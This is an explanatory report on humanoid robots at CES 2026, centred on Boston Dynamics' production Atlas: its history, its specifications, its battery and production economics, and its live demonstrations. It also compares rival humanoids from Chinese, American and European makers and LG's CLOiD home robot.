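# Humanoid robots at CES 2026 and the race between Boston Dynamics, Tesla and rivals

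## What is a humanoid robot, and who was building them before CES 2026?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Universities and a handful of companies have built them for decades, mostly for research. In the 2020s carmakers, start-ups and governments began investing heavily in turning them into products, at first for factories and warehouses and later perhaps for homes. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts company controlled by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, showed its humanoid, Atlas, to a live audience for the first time at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) presented the event as a new stage in a competition with Tesla, the electric-car maker that is developing the Optimus humanoid, and other rivals. Many of these are Chinese, and Chinese makers already ship most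 of the world's humanoids.

In *Humanoid Robots* (2025), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, defines a humanoid by its purpose as well as its anatomy. The robot should be able to do tasks in a space designed for humans without anyone having to adapt the space. Commercially, this matters more than having a head or legs. A factory gains little from a human-shaped robot if it must rebuild the workstation around it, while a two-armed robot on wheels may fit without changes. Some counts of humanoids therefore include wheeled models.

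### Terms that makers use

A **degree of freedom** is one independent way a joint can move. A door hinge has one, because the door can only swing. A human shoulder has three, because the arm can swing forward, lift sideways and twist. The version of Atlas that Boston Dynamics now manufactures has 56 in total, according to Crowe (2026) in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*. Extra degrees of freedom help a robot reach around things and turn objects in its hands, but they also mean more parts to control and repair.

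An **actuator** is the unit that moves a joint. In an electric robot, it consists of a motor, gears and sensors. The motor that raises a car window is a simpler example. Hydraulic actuators use pressurized oil instead, as in an excavator's arm.

**Payload** is the weight a robot can lift, and the figure means little unless you also know how long the robot can keep lifting it. A traveller who can lift a heavy suitcase into a car boot once could not do it every minute of an eight-hour shift. Crowe puts Atlas's maximum payload at 110 pounds (50 kg).

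**Teleoperation** means controlling a robot from a distance. The operator of a humanoid often wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms by moving their own. Companies use teleoperation to give demonstrations and to record training data. The American Bazaar described a session in which Kevin Bergamin, a machine learning scientist at Boston Dynamics, guided Atlas's hands and arms through each task until the robot succeeded. The recordings were then used for training.

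A robot is **autonomous** when it acts without a person steering it, but it doesn't necessarily adapt to its surroundings. A washing machine is autonomous in this sense, yet it will run its full cycle with an empty drum. A robot vacuum cleaner can also adapt, for example by going around a misplaced chair. A humanoid that dances on a stage with nobody at the controls may just be running a fixed routine, as a washing machine does.

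### Why give a robot a human shape?

People have built stairs, door handles, shelves, aisles and hand tools to fit their own bodies. A machine of about the same size and reach could, in principle, take over a job at an existing workstation and move to a different job the next day. IFR says that a general-purpose robot with a human form "could have an advantage" to the extent that our surroundings suit the human body. It links demand for such a robot to persistent labour shortages and ageing populations in most developed economies. A newer reason for the human form is that robots can now learn skills from human demonstrations, which carry over more directly when the robot has two arms and two hands in roughly the same places as the demonstrator's.

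A humanoid robot doesn't have to move like a person. When Boston Dynamics introduced the electric Atlas in 2024, it called the humanoid form a useful design for a world made for people, but it didn't limit the robot to a human range of motion. A robot that can rotate its arm all the way around can do so instead of turning its whole body.

However, factories already have a strong alternative to humanoids in the ordinary industrial robot, a programmable arm usually bolted to the floor. IFR (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, after factories had installed more than 600,000 in a single year. IFR judges that humanoids will not compete with these machines on speed, precision, reliability or repeatability. An arm draws power from the wall and cannot fall over, while a humanoid must balance constantly and its battery does not last a full working day.

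For jobs that require moving about, wheels are the obvious alternative to legs. Boston Dynamics itself sells a wheeled robot, Stretch, for unloading boxes. It has a square base and a single arm with seven degrees of freedom and a pad of suction cups at the end. It can lift boxes of up to 50 pounds and doesn't need a head or a second arm. Fewer joints mean fewer actuators to buy, power and maintain, which is the main reason to expect a wheeled machine to cost less than a humanoid for the same narrow task.

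A falling humanoid is also a danger to people nearby. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, told Deccan Herald that he would not go within three feet of a humanoid, because the strength that makes it useful also makes it dangerous when it loses its balance. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International said in the same article that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, especially once they leave workplaces where people are trained. In 2025, according to IFR, the responsible international committee had only just begun to write a safety standard for robots that need active balancing to stay upright.

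Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that there will be plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but that they will look like neither people nor today's machines. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his prediction that they will have wheels in place of feet, two at first and perhaps more later, and will still be called "humanoid". Boston Dynamics has since put wheels on Atlas. *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reports that the wheeled version is a research platform for testing motors and whole-body control, and that the company will not sell it.

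The case for a human shape rests on variety. A fixed arm is better for one task repeated a million times. A humanoid starts to make sense when the tasks change often and the building cannot be altered, and even then it is mostly the arms, hands and height that let the robot work there. Legs help on stairs, kerbs and rubble, which a modern car plant mostly lacks.

### Atlas and its owners, 1992 to 2025

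Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had run a laboratory for legged machines. The US military paid for much of the company's early work, including BigDog, a four-legged load carrier, and PETMAN, a two-legged machine for testing chemical protection suits. Boston Dynamics then developed Atlas from PETMAN for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA wanted robots that could help after disasters such as the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and it set up a prize competition, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, to spur their development.

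The first Atlas stood six feet two inches tall and weighed 330 pounds. It had 28 hydraulically actuated joints, an on-board pump to drive them and two interchangeable sets of hands (DARPA, 2013). DARPA supplied the robot to seven teams that had qualified in a simulated round, and described it as "essentially a physical shell" for the software each team would write. Even with that software, the robot was far from autonomous. A cable connected it to an outside power supply and to a computer that a human operator used to issue commands (DARPA, *Atlas Robot Debuts*). Boston Dynamics moved the power supply on board and made the communication wireless in time for the finals in June 2015.

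A rival humanoid, DRC-HUBO from the Korean institute KAIST, won them. Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge* reported that it completed the eight-task course in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, ahead of 22 other robots, and took the $2 million prize. An Atlas controlled by a Florida team, IHMC Robotics, came second, about six minutes slower. DRC-HUBO could avoid walking by kneeling down and rolling on wheels on its knees. Jun Ho Oh, who led the KAIST team, told IEEE Spectrum that he chose this design because walking on two legs is fragile: "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." He still saw advantages in the human form for human surroundings, and his design kept that form while removing some of the risk. Walking robots have improved a great deal since 2015, but Brooks was still stressing the same trade-off ten years later.

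Google completed its purchase of Boston Dynamics on 13 December 2013 for an undisclosed price, according to *Google Buys Boston Dynamics, Gets a Bunch of Scary Robots* (Chang, 2013). It was one of several robotics companies that Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone software, gathered for Google. Rubin left in 2014, and former employees said the team then struggled to find its place. In June 2017 Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese technology group SoftBank. Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017) quoted Arnis Mangolds, a robotics expert who had worked with the company. He thought it was probably the leading American firm in its field, but that its technology was "not ready for prime time" and few owners were willing to wait.

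Boston Dynamics released its first commercial product, the dog-like robot Spot, in June 2020, while SoftBank owned the company. Hyundai agreed to buy a controlling stake that December and completed the deal in June 2021, valuing the whole firm at $1.1 billion. Boston Dynamics (2021) gave Hyundai's share as 80 percent, which matches the $880 million purchase price in Crowe's account. SoftBank kept the rest, and Hyundai moved to buy that remaining stake in June 2026. The change of owner mattered for Atlas because Hyundai, as a carmaker, could fund the robot, test it in its own factories and be its first customer.

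Atlas remained a research machine throughout these years. Boston Dynamics replaced the large 2013 robot with a smaller, battery-powered model that was still hydraulic, and published videos of it running, vaulting and doing backflips. Engineers wrote the algorithms behind those movements by hand. The videos made Atlas famous, and the company learned a lot about balance and whole-body control, but acrobatics such as backflips had no use in a warehouse.

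In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and, within a day, introduced a fully electric one. Hydraulics deliver great force from a small joint, but they need a pump, hoses and fluid, which all require maintenance. In its own history of the robot, Boston Dynamics (2026) says it switched to make Atlas less complex, quieter and more energy efficient, with the larger aim of building a humanoid that customers could deploy and maintain. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* contrasts the bulky, stiff robot that its reporters met in 2021 with the electric one, which can turn its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees and get up off the floor using only its feet.

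The company's engineers also came to rely less on hand-written routines to program Atlas and more on learning, partly by trial and error in simulation and partly from teleoperated demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute, which works with Boston Dynamics on this, says large models need fewer demonstrations for each new skill as they improve. In 2025 the team focused on one job, parts sequencing, which means sorting car parts into the order the assembly line needs them. That autumn it tested Atlas at Hyundai's new plant in Georgia while a *60 Minutes* crew watched.

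At the end of 2025, Boston Dynamics had more than thirty years of experience with legged robots but no humanoid product on the market. Its business came from two other robots, Spot and Stretch. Crowe reports that the company deployed more than 500 robots during the year and had revenue of around $130 million.

### The other makers at the end of 2025

Few others were building humanoids when Boston Dynamics began work on Atlas, but that changed quickly in the 2020s. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) names Nvidia, Tesla and Amazon among the large American backers of humanoids. It also notes that China's industry ministry has published detailed goals for mass production and expects humanoids to be as disruptive as computers or smartphones.

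Tesla announced its humanoid, Optimus, in 2021 and showed the first working prototypes a year later. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promised to use the robot in the company's factories and sell it to the public, but Tesla had not begun selling it by the end of 2025.

Three Chinese companies are mentioned most often. Unitree, of Hangzhou, became known for inexpensive four-legged robots and sells small, agile, low-priced humanoids, many of them to laboratories and universities. AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2023, makes both legged and wheeled models and grew within three years into one of the largest producers by volume. UBTech, of Shenzhen, is older and is listed in Hong Kong. Its Walker S series is meant for factory work, particularly in car plants.

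The other American makers had mostly picked a first market. Agility Robotics, a 2015 spin-off from Oregon State University, builds Digit, which moves containers in warehouses and factories. Figure, a California start-up founded in 2022, tested its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its former head of product safety sued the company for wrongful termination in November 2025. Apptronik, which spun out of the University of Texas at Austin, develops Apollo, a humanoid for industrial work, and has tried it with Mercedes-Benz. 1X, which began in Norway and moved its headquarters to California, started taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a soft-bodied robot for the home.

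Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Crowe that putting humanoids in homes first was the wrong strategy because they cost too much, can do too little and have no safety standards to meet. He also complained that most competitors were giving demonstrations or selling robots as platforms in the hope that someone else would find a use for them. Playter was promoting his own company's approach, but he pointed to a real difference. A university may buy a small humanoid for research, while a car plant wants one that can do a shift's work, yet each purchase adds one robot to the maker's total.

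### Why launch a robot at CES?

CES takes its name from the Consumer Electronics Show, and televisions and laptops still fill much of it, but exhibitors now include carmakers, chip companies and robot builders. The show attracts companies because reporters, investors, suppliers and possible customers are all in Las Vegas in the same week of January, and because both companies in a partnership can announce it on one stage. The drawback is that many announcements compete for attention. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics unveils production-ready version of Atlas robot at CES 2026* (2026) mentions hundreds from major brands during the week. Boston Dynamics had help getting noticed because its launch was part of Hyundai's own media presentation, as Boston Dynamics (2026) noted in its press release.

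Live shows are risky for makers of humanoids, who normally publish videos and can choose the best take. WBUR recalls that one of Russia's first humanoids fell on its face in front of an audience in November 2025. Walking across a stage without a cut shows that a robot can keep its balance for those few minutes, but not that it can decide for itself where to walk. At CES, an engineer was steering Atlas from nearby.

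## What did Boston Dynamics show and announce about Atlas at CES?

### The stage demonstration

Hyundai held its presentation on Monday 5 January 2026 in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom, the day before its exhibition booth opened. A group of Spot robots began the show by dancing in step to a K-pop song. Zachary Jackowski, who runs the Atlas programme at Boston Dynamics, then introduced Atlas, and a life-sized robot got up from the floor. WBUR reported that it walked around the stage for several minutes, sometimes waving to the crowd or swivelling its head. Crowe also saw it spin and bend. The performance appeared flawless and ended with the robot swinging its arms towards a second, blue Atlas that did not move.

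Boston Dynamics showed two different machines. The one that walked was the electric prototype from 2024, a research robot. The blue one was a static model of the product version, which Boston Dynamics intends to build in quantity. BGR's *Hyundai Revealed Boston Dynamics' Next-Gen Humanoid Robots* (2026) described the product version as not functional at the time of the announcement. The product version is also taller, at 1.9 metres against 1.75 metres for the research model, according to The Decoder. The specification that the company published that day is for the product version, so the live demonstration did not test it.

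An engineer piloted the prototype from nearby, although Jackowski said that Atlas would move around on its own in real use. The pilot of a legged robot usually chooses its direction and gestures, while onboard software moves the joints and keeps the robot upright. The show was therefore good evidence of Atlas's ability to balance and to get up from the floor, which matters in a factory because people would otherwise have to lift a 90 kg machine after every fall. Atlas did not handle any objects, and the show gave no evidence of whether it could recognise parts or plan a job.

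Even a piloted walk was unusual to see live, because the company had guarded the prototype closely until then, according to TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026). In a webinar about the new hardware, Boston Dynamics engineers cautioned that most companies publish videos in which robots never fall, but "in the lab, robots fall all the time". A live show rules out discarded takes, but it is only one attempt, and a robot that fell in one performance out of ten would have a 90 percent chance of getting through any given show.

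### The booth demonstrations

The more informative demonstration came the next day at Hyundai's booth in the Las Vegas Convention Center, where the prototype repeated the parts-sequencing job it had tried at Hyundai's Georgia plant in autumn 2025. It picked up roof mouldings, the trim strips that run along a car's roof, and placed them one at a time in the slots of a multi-tier rack. The Investor (2026) reported that it did this under an "autonomous AI policy", meaning trained software that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement. Boston Dynamics engineers had trained the policy over several days with newly collected data.

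Engineers in teleoperation gear stood beside the robot, ready to take over if it made a mistake, and the company used their corrections as further training data. Aya Durbin, who leads the work on applications for Atlas, called the demonstration "a live experiment". The robot had to find, grasp and place real car parts in front of the public, which is much closer to factory work than walking around a stage, but its engineers had prepared it for the task. The Investor's report does not give the number of times they had to step in per hundred parts, which would help show how reliably the robot worked.

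Crowe noted that Boston Dynamics ran both autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations throughout the week, so a visitor's clip of Atlas moving at CES doesn't show whether a person was controlling it. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) also scheduled hourly sessions about its robots. The product version of Atlas was on display, and Atlas won a "Best Robot" award from the technology publisher CNET Group that week.

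### What the specification means in a factory

The sales sheet for the product version, Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), gives these figures:

| Feature | Announced figure |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Reach | 2.3 m |
| Payload | 50 kg for a moment, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting |
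| Battery swap | 3 minutes |
| Battery charging | 1.5 hours |
| Operating temperature | -20 to 40 °C |
| Control | Autonomous, virtual-reality headset or tablet |
| Safety | Detects people, works without a fence |

The announced specifications describe what Atlas's hardware should be able to do, but the software can't yet make full use of it. Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behaviour for Atlas, told Koetsier in an interview for *Boston Dynamics* that control algorithms and AI were still among the main bottlenecks.

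Hyundai says most of Atlas's 56 degrees of freedom can rotate fully. The robot can therefore take a part from a shelf and put it on a rack behind itself without stepping around, which saves time and floor space in a narrow aisle. *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* (2026), an essay by a robotics researcher, cites a CES video in which the prototype reverses itself this way mid-task. Crowe describes a four-fingered hand, while Hyundai Motor Group (2026) describes a three-fingered gripper. The fingers and palms have touch sensors, which help a robot detect when a part is slipping.

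Atlas has a reach of 2.3 metres, which should cover most shelves that a tall worker can use without a step. The engineers considered leaving out the joint that tilts the head, to save an actuator, but kept it so that Atlas could see its own feet and look up at a high shelf.

Atlas's 30 kg limit for repeated lifts is more relevant to planning a job than its 50 kg maximum. If the job leaves only one hand free, the limit drops to 20 kg. Roof mouldings are light, so the booth demonstration provides little evidence about any of these limits.

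Atlas can work in temperatures ranging from those of a frozen-food warehouse, typically about -18 °C, to those of a plant without air conditioning on a very hot summer day. It also has an IP67 rating, meaning its casing keeps out dust and can survive a short time under water. Boston Dynamics says this lets users spray or wipe the robot clean.

Atlas is meant to work autonomously in normal production, but a person can also teleoperate it with a headset or, more simply, steer it with a tablet. It connects to the software that factories and warehouses use to assign work, and it can read barcodes and radio tags to identify parts. Boston Dynamics says that a customer can adapt Atlas to its own application in less than a day and then copy a learned skill to every other Atlas it has. The claim of less than a day looks optimistic because the booth demonstration took several days of training, although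 that robot was a prototype and the company expects its partnership with Google DeepMind to speed up learning.

**Human detection.** Factories usually put powerful robots behind fences. Atlas instead detects people with cameras all around its head, pauses when someone comes within a set radius and waits for them to pass. This lets it share an aisle and move between workstations, but it also slows the robot down. If people walked past 30 times an hour and each pause lasted ten seconds, Atlas would lose five minutes of every hour. Pausing also doesn't remove the danger of a fall. The cameras' view is partly blocked by handles on the robot's back, which engineers added so that people could move it safely when it was switched off.

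### How many battery swaps does a 24-hour day need?

In ordinary use, Atlas's battery lasts four hours on a charge. With three minutes for the swap, each cycle takes 243 minutes, so running around the clock requires about six swaps a day (1,440 minutes ÷ 243 = 5.9), which take about 18 minutes in total. Heavy lifting shortens the cycle to 123 minutes, which means about twelve swaps a day, taking 35 minutes.

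If the walk to the charging station took two minutes each way, the daily loss would rise to about 40 minutes in ordinary use and 80 with heavy lifting. The robot would lose far more time standing at a charger. If it worked for four hours and then recharged for an hour and a half, it would be available for only 73 percent of the day, or 57 percent if it was lifting heavy loads.

One spare set of batteries per robot is enough, because a used set recharges in 90 minutes, before the next swap is due even under heavy lifting. A charger that handles one set at a time could serve two robots in ordinary use, but only one under heavy lifting.

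The hardware team considered a fast-charging built-in battery but found that a whole fleet would draw too much power. Hyundai wanted Atlas to run continuously because it eventually plans to use the robot in general assembly, where the line rarely stops. Atlas therefore carries two batteries, and one can power it while it changes the other. The charger runs on an ordinary 110-volt supply, or optionally 220, so customers should not have to rewire their buildings. Boston Dynamics did not show a battery swap on stage in January, but Electronics For You later reported that Atlas could return to its station, change its battery and go back to work.

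### Designing Atlas for mass production

The new Atlas looks stranger than the prototype. Its legs are bowed and its head is a flat disc with a ring of light where a face would be. Much of its appearance comes from Boston Dynamics' decision to use as few different parts as possible.

The main step was to use the same actuators throughout the body. Older Boston Dynamics robots used different actuators in different joints because each joint had its own needs for size and strength. The company then developed a compact actuator that it says performs two to five times better, depending on the measure, than anything it could buy. An actuator that is strong enough for the hip and small enough for the ankle can be used in both. The engineers describe two types of motor that can serve any joint, while Hyundai counts three core types among more than fifty motors, perhaps because only one of the counts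 includes the hands.

The limbs are interchangeable too. The left and right arms are the same part, and so are the legs, which have no front or back. A factory can keep one spare arm that fits either side and, according to Boston Dynamics, replace any limb in under five minutes. Repeated parts also make it easier to improve reliability, because engineers find rare faults by building many copies of a component and seeing which ones fail, and each robot contains dozens of nearly identical actuators. The disadvantage is that a small change to one part can have a larger effect on the whole robot. Making an actuator slightly longer, for example, can add four times that length to the robot's height.

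Powerful motors in a small space also get hot, so the team shaped the outside of the actuators into cooling fins and used only one fan, in the head. This left fewer parts that could break, but it put hot surfaces where people might touch them. The designers added padding and left gaps of at least an inch where a joint could trap a hand. The knees and elbows are offset partly to create these gaps, and the offset also lets the limbs move further.

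Rodriguez described the result as "almost an order of magnitude reduction in complexity" compared with the previous Atlas, with performance at least as good. He also defended the cost of legs. A wheeled base that can move in any direction usually has four wheels with two actuators each, one to drive and one to steer, and he said that total of eight was almost the same number as in two legs. This weakens the argument that wheels are much simpler for robots that must move sideways in tight spaces, though it doesn't apply to a basic cart that only drives and turns.

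*How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* acknowledges that learning from people can be harder for a robot that looks less human. It argues that robots can start from human demonstrations and then improve by trial and error, and that training on human video already helps robots with bodies quite different from ours. That seems plausible for picking up and placing parts, but less certain for delicate finger work, where the shape of the hand matters more.

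Boston Dynamics also designed every component to suit the car industry's supply chains. Car-parts makers produce motors, gears and electronics in large numbers and to strict quality standards, so a robot that uses similar parts can benefit from their factories and prices. The most important supplier is Hyundai Mobis, a sister company that makes car parts. Boston Dynamics is its first commercial customer for robot components. The Investor (2026) put actuators at about 60 percent of a humanoid's material cost. At that share, making them 20 percent cheaper would cut the robot's total material cost by 12 percent.

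Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* (2026) describes the agreement with Mobis as a "cooperation framework", under which Mobis will supply actuators once Atlas enters mass production. The first robots did not depend on it. The "product version" of January 2026 is best understood as an early production model that the company still expected to change. In the webinar, the engineers said that the head was in its fifth version and that there would "certainly be 6 and 7" before the product shipped.

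### The commitments of 5 January

In its press release, Boston Dynamics (2026) made four commitments about production and sales:

- It would start building the new Atlas at its Boston headquarters immediately.
- All the robots for 2026 already had takers. Fleets would go to Hyundai's training centre, the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), and to Google DeepMind in the coming months.
- Other customers would follow from early 2027.
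- Hyundai planned a new American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year.

Jackowski went slightly further on stage and said that production had already begun, according to RobotShop's *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* (2026). Neither he nor the press release said how many robots the company would build in 2026, so "fully committed" could mean a dozen machines or several hundred. The two recipients also had their own reasons to take them, since Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind is a research partner that needs robots to develop its AI models. Their orders were therefore not yet evidence that an independent factory owner would pay for an Atlas.

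Boston Dynamics did not announce a price for Atlas. TechRadar guessed that it would cost two to three times as much as a Spot, which generally sells for $75,000, or $150,000 to $225,000. Boston Dynamics says that most customers will recover their investment within two years. At TechRadar's prices, each Atlas would have to save its owner $75,000 to $112,500 a year, not counting maintenance or software fees. A robot might save that much by covering several shifts a day, but probably not if it worked a single shift and needed a person to watch over it.

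The factory, which Hyundai had first announced in August 2025, was the largest and least settled promise. At CES, Hyundai set 2028 as the target for reaching its full capacity of 30,000 robots a year. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) placed production at Hyundai's Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia, and took all 30,000 to be Atlas robots, as Jackowski did on stage. Hyundai's own announcement refers only to 30,000 "robot units", which could include Spot and Stretch.

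A rate of 30,000 robots a year, or 82 a day, is about 60 times the number that Boston Dynamics deployed in 2025. If all of them were Atlases, with more than fifty motors each, the factory would need over 1.5 million motors a year, which explains why Hyundai brought in a car-parts maker. Demand on that scale would depend on Atlas doing useful work in Hyundai's own plants, where the company plans to introduce it from 2028. In October 2026, The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* reported that the robot was still training in Georgia.

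## Which other humanoids were at the show, and what could they do?

The CES organisers listed 38 exhibitors under humanoid robotics, and CNMRA, a robotics trade site, reported that 21 of them, more than half, were Chinese. Chinese companies made up only a quarter of all robotics exhibitors (149 of 598). CNMRA suspected that the official list of humanoid exhibitors was incomplete. It named 25 Chinese companies in its own account, although some brought hands, arms or four-legged machines instead of complete humanoids.

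Counterpoint Research's *CES 2026 Robotics Announcements Recap* (2026) counted 161 robotics announcements on the show floor and online, about 40 percent from China and 25 percent from the United States. Humanoids and industrial robots had the most announcements. The total also includes chips, software and vacuum cleaners, and one company could make several announcements, so the tally is a better guide to who was seeking attention than to who had a working robot.

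Tesla did not exhibit, so visitors could not compare Optimus with its rivals. 21st Century Tech's *CES 2026 Lists 38 Companies In The Humanoid Robotics Category* noted that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft brought no humanoids either. Most of the humanoids came from younger companies, often with small stands. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Humanoids Were Everywhere at America’s Top Tech Show* (2026) described Chinese robots playing table tennis, sweeping floors and practising kung fu.

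### How to read a trade-show demonstration

Dancing and boxing look difficult because they are difficult for people, but for a robot, a dance mostly tests motors and balance. Sensors in the joints measure where each limb is, and a motion sensor in the body detects when the robot starts to tip. The robot doesn't need to recognise anything around it, and on a flat stage it can perform the same moves every time.

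Balance also suits training in simulation, where a robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. Unitree's staff told Henry Hickson, a researcher at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, that the company used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software gets a reward for doing well (Hickson, 2026, *New frontiers in robotics at CES 2026*). It added instabilities to the simulation so that the software would learn to cope with disturbances. A robot trained this way has a good chance of keeping its balance at a real show, where the floor and its own joints never behave exactly as they do in the simulation.

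Folding laundry tests a robot's perception and hands. A towel changes shape with every pull, and its corners disappear under the rest of the cloth. The robot has to look again after each movement, find an edge and grip it firmly without dragging the whole towel along. The head of the touch-sensor maker Aidin Robotics said at a Seoul seminar that folding laundry looks easier to people than running but is harder for a robot (권, 2026, *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*).

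It also matters whether a person is controlling the robot. A boxing robot that chose its own punches would have to watch its opponent and react, but one with a human operator only has to carry out commands and stay on its feet. Boston Dynamics staff told Hickson that teleoperators controlled much of the Atlas demonstration. Moving the object a robot is reaching for can show whether it is following a fixed routine, because it will miss the object if it is.

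### Unitree and EngineAI

Unitree drew crowds with a continuous programme of boxing, dancing and acrobatics. Hickson found the robots' progress in movement impressive, but he described the show as largely remote controlled and short of practical uses. The company put two of its G1 humanoids in a ring together, and BGR's *4 Cool Robots You Might Have Missed From CES 2026* called the fight "more clunky than impressive", but accepted that it proved the robots were stable. Staying upright after a punch is an achievement because the push comes from outside and at an awkward moment. That ability would be useful in a crowded warehouse, although a robot working there would also need to pick things up.

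Unitree also brought the H2, a new full-sized humanoid that CNMRA said had better dynamic movement than earlier models. Unitree was already mass-producing the G1, and CNMRA counted the company among the exhibitors that showed the strongest signs of being able to manufacture in volume.

Hickson says the boxing robots cost upwards of $6,000. That figure may not apply to the robots in the ring, because Unitree's smaller R1 went on sale in 2025 for about that much and the G1 costs considerably more. A university department or a keen individual could afford either model, and Unitree lets buyers customise them.

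EngineAI, another Chinese company, showed its T800 to a Western audience for the first time. The robot has roughly adult proportions and performs martial arts moves. It was already known for a video of it kicking the company's chief executive. BGR attributes the strength of its kicks to joints that produce high torque, or turning force.

Kicking is demanding for a legged robot because one leg has to carry the whole body while the other accelerates, and the impact then pushes the robot backwards. But a kick needs high force for only a fraction of a second, whereas a robot lifting boxes all day is often limited by how quickly its motors overheat. EngineAI calls the T800 a general-purpose robot. It was unclear when the company would sell it in the West.

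### AgiBot's American debut

AgiBot, one of the world's largest makers of humanoids, used CES to enter the US market with three lines of robots. The full-sized A2 is a guide for showrooms and presentations (AGIBOT, 2026). The X2 is about half that size and is for entertainment, research and teaching. The G2 is for factories and has wheels instead of legs. A company representative told BGR that wheels save battery power and make more sense on flat floors.

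On the stand, the robots posed for selfies, copied dance moves and served drinks that someone else had prepared. AgiBot had also promised coordinated group displays. Poses and synchronised dances can be fixed routines. Handing over a drink is harder because, unless an operator does it for the robot, the robot must notice when the person has taken hold of the cup.

AgiBot's main claim was a total of 5,000 robots, which it described as shipped in one part of its statement and produced in another. Those could be quite different results, because a robot can be produced without reaching a customer. The company's announcement did not include prices for any of the three robot lines.

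### Robots that handled objects

The demonstrations closest to paid work were less popular with the crowds. A British start-up called Humanoid exhibited with Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other machine parts. Its robot, the HMND 01 Alpha, has a heavy rectangular base on wheels and a body that moves up and down. Hickson watched it transfer metal rings smoothly from one bin to another. Rings are much easier to handle than towels because they are rigid and all alike, but factories have many parts like that. Humanoid is selling to industry first and plans a legged version for homes in the longer term. Agility Robotics, which also works with Schaeffler, brought its legged warehouse robot and told Hickson it had no plans for the home.

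Galbot, a Chinese company, also showed a robot on wheels, which stacked crates in a mock warehouse and served customers in a miniature convenience store. Its staff said they had to tune their AI models for each type of robot and that a shortage of training data was holding them back. A skill that works on one robot may therefore need more training on another, which makes it harder to combine the achievements of different companies.

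Neura Robotics, a German company, showed its 4NE1 (pronounced "for anyone") and a smaller version. Counterpoint described live demonstrations of robots that learned collectively and adapted as they went, whereas CNMRA described a display of design concepts for perception and safe collaboration. 21st Century Tech lists a load of 100 kg and a top speed of 5 km/h, a brisk walking pace. That load is twice the most Atlas can lift momentarily, but 21st Century Tech doesn't state how long it can be held, and neither Counterpoint nor CNMRA reported any heavy lifting at the show.

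Sharpa concentrated on its robot's hand, the SharpaWave, which has 22 degrees of freedom. The robot made a paper windmill, played blackjack and took photographs. BGR found the tasks very specific and the robot slow, as though it were "triple-checking before every action". Paper is almost as hard to handle as cloth, so the windmill was probably the most difficult manual task on the show floor, though Sharpa chose it and could prepare for it.

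Fourier's GR-3, a soft-skinned humanoid for care homes and hospitals, played noughts and crosses with visitors and never lost. Hickson drew with it. A very simple program can play this game without ever losing, so the robot's record is no sign of intelligence. Its ability to follow the game and make its moves a few inches from a stranger's hands is more interesting.

Hickson collected several prices, which most other reporters did not:

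| Robot | Price | Intended buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Booster's child-sized humanoid | $10,000 | Schools and other robotics teaching |
| SwitchBot H1, on wheels | $10,000 (target) | Homes |
| Galaxea's two-armed humanoid | $70,000 | Research laboratories |
| Fourier GR-3 | $100,000 | Care providers, but mainly laboratories so far |

Booster had the clearest evidence of demand. Many of its robots, arranged like pupils in a classroom, wore red "SOLD" signs. The H1 had learned to tidy up and load a washing machine by watching people, but it was still slower than they were and had no firm release date.

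Apart from that target for the H1, these prices are for teaching and research robots, whose buyers expect to do some of the work of making them useful. A factory needs to know the cost of each part moved, including breakdowns and supervision. S&P Global's *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five at CES* (2026) found that most teams expected to supply research or pilot projects over the next few years, but they gave few details about timing and even fewer about price.

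### LG's CLOiD: a robot for housework

LG's CLOiD was the most prominent home robot at the show, partly because LG already sells the washing machines and refrigerators the robot would use. LG presented it as a step towards a "Zero Labor Home". It has a screen for a face, two arms, and a wheeled base that uses navigation technology from LG's robot vacuums.

LG Electronics (2026) put CLOiD on wheels for stability, safety and cost. Most of the robot's weight is near the floor, so it is less likely to tip over if a child or a pet bumps into it. But it can't climb stairs, and its body tilts only far enough to pick things up from knee height, so it can't reach objects on the floor.

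Each arm has seven degrees of freedom, like a human arm. Six are enough, in principle, to put the hand at any position and angle within reach. The seventh lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still, which helps when the robot reaches into a cupboard or the drum of a washing machine. Each hand has five fingers that move independently. LG says it trained the AI that controls the arms and hands on tens of thousands of hours of household tasks.

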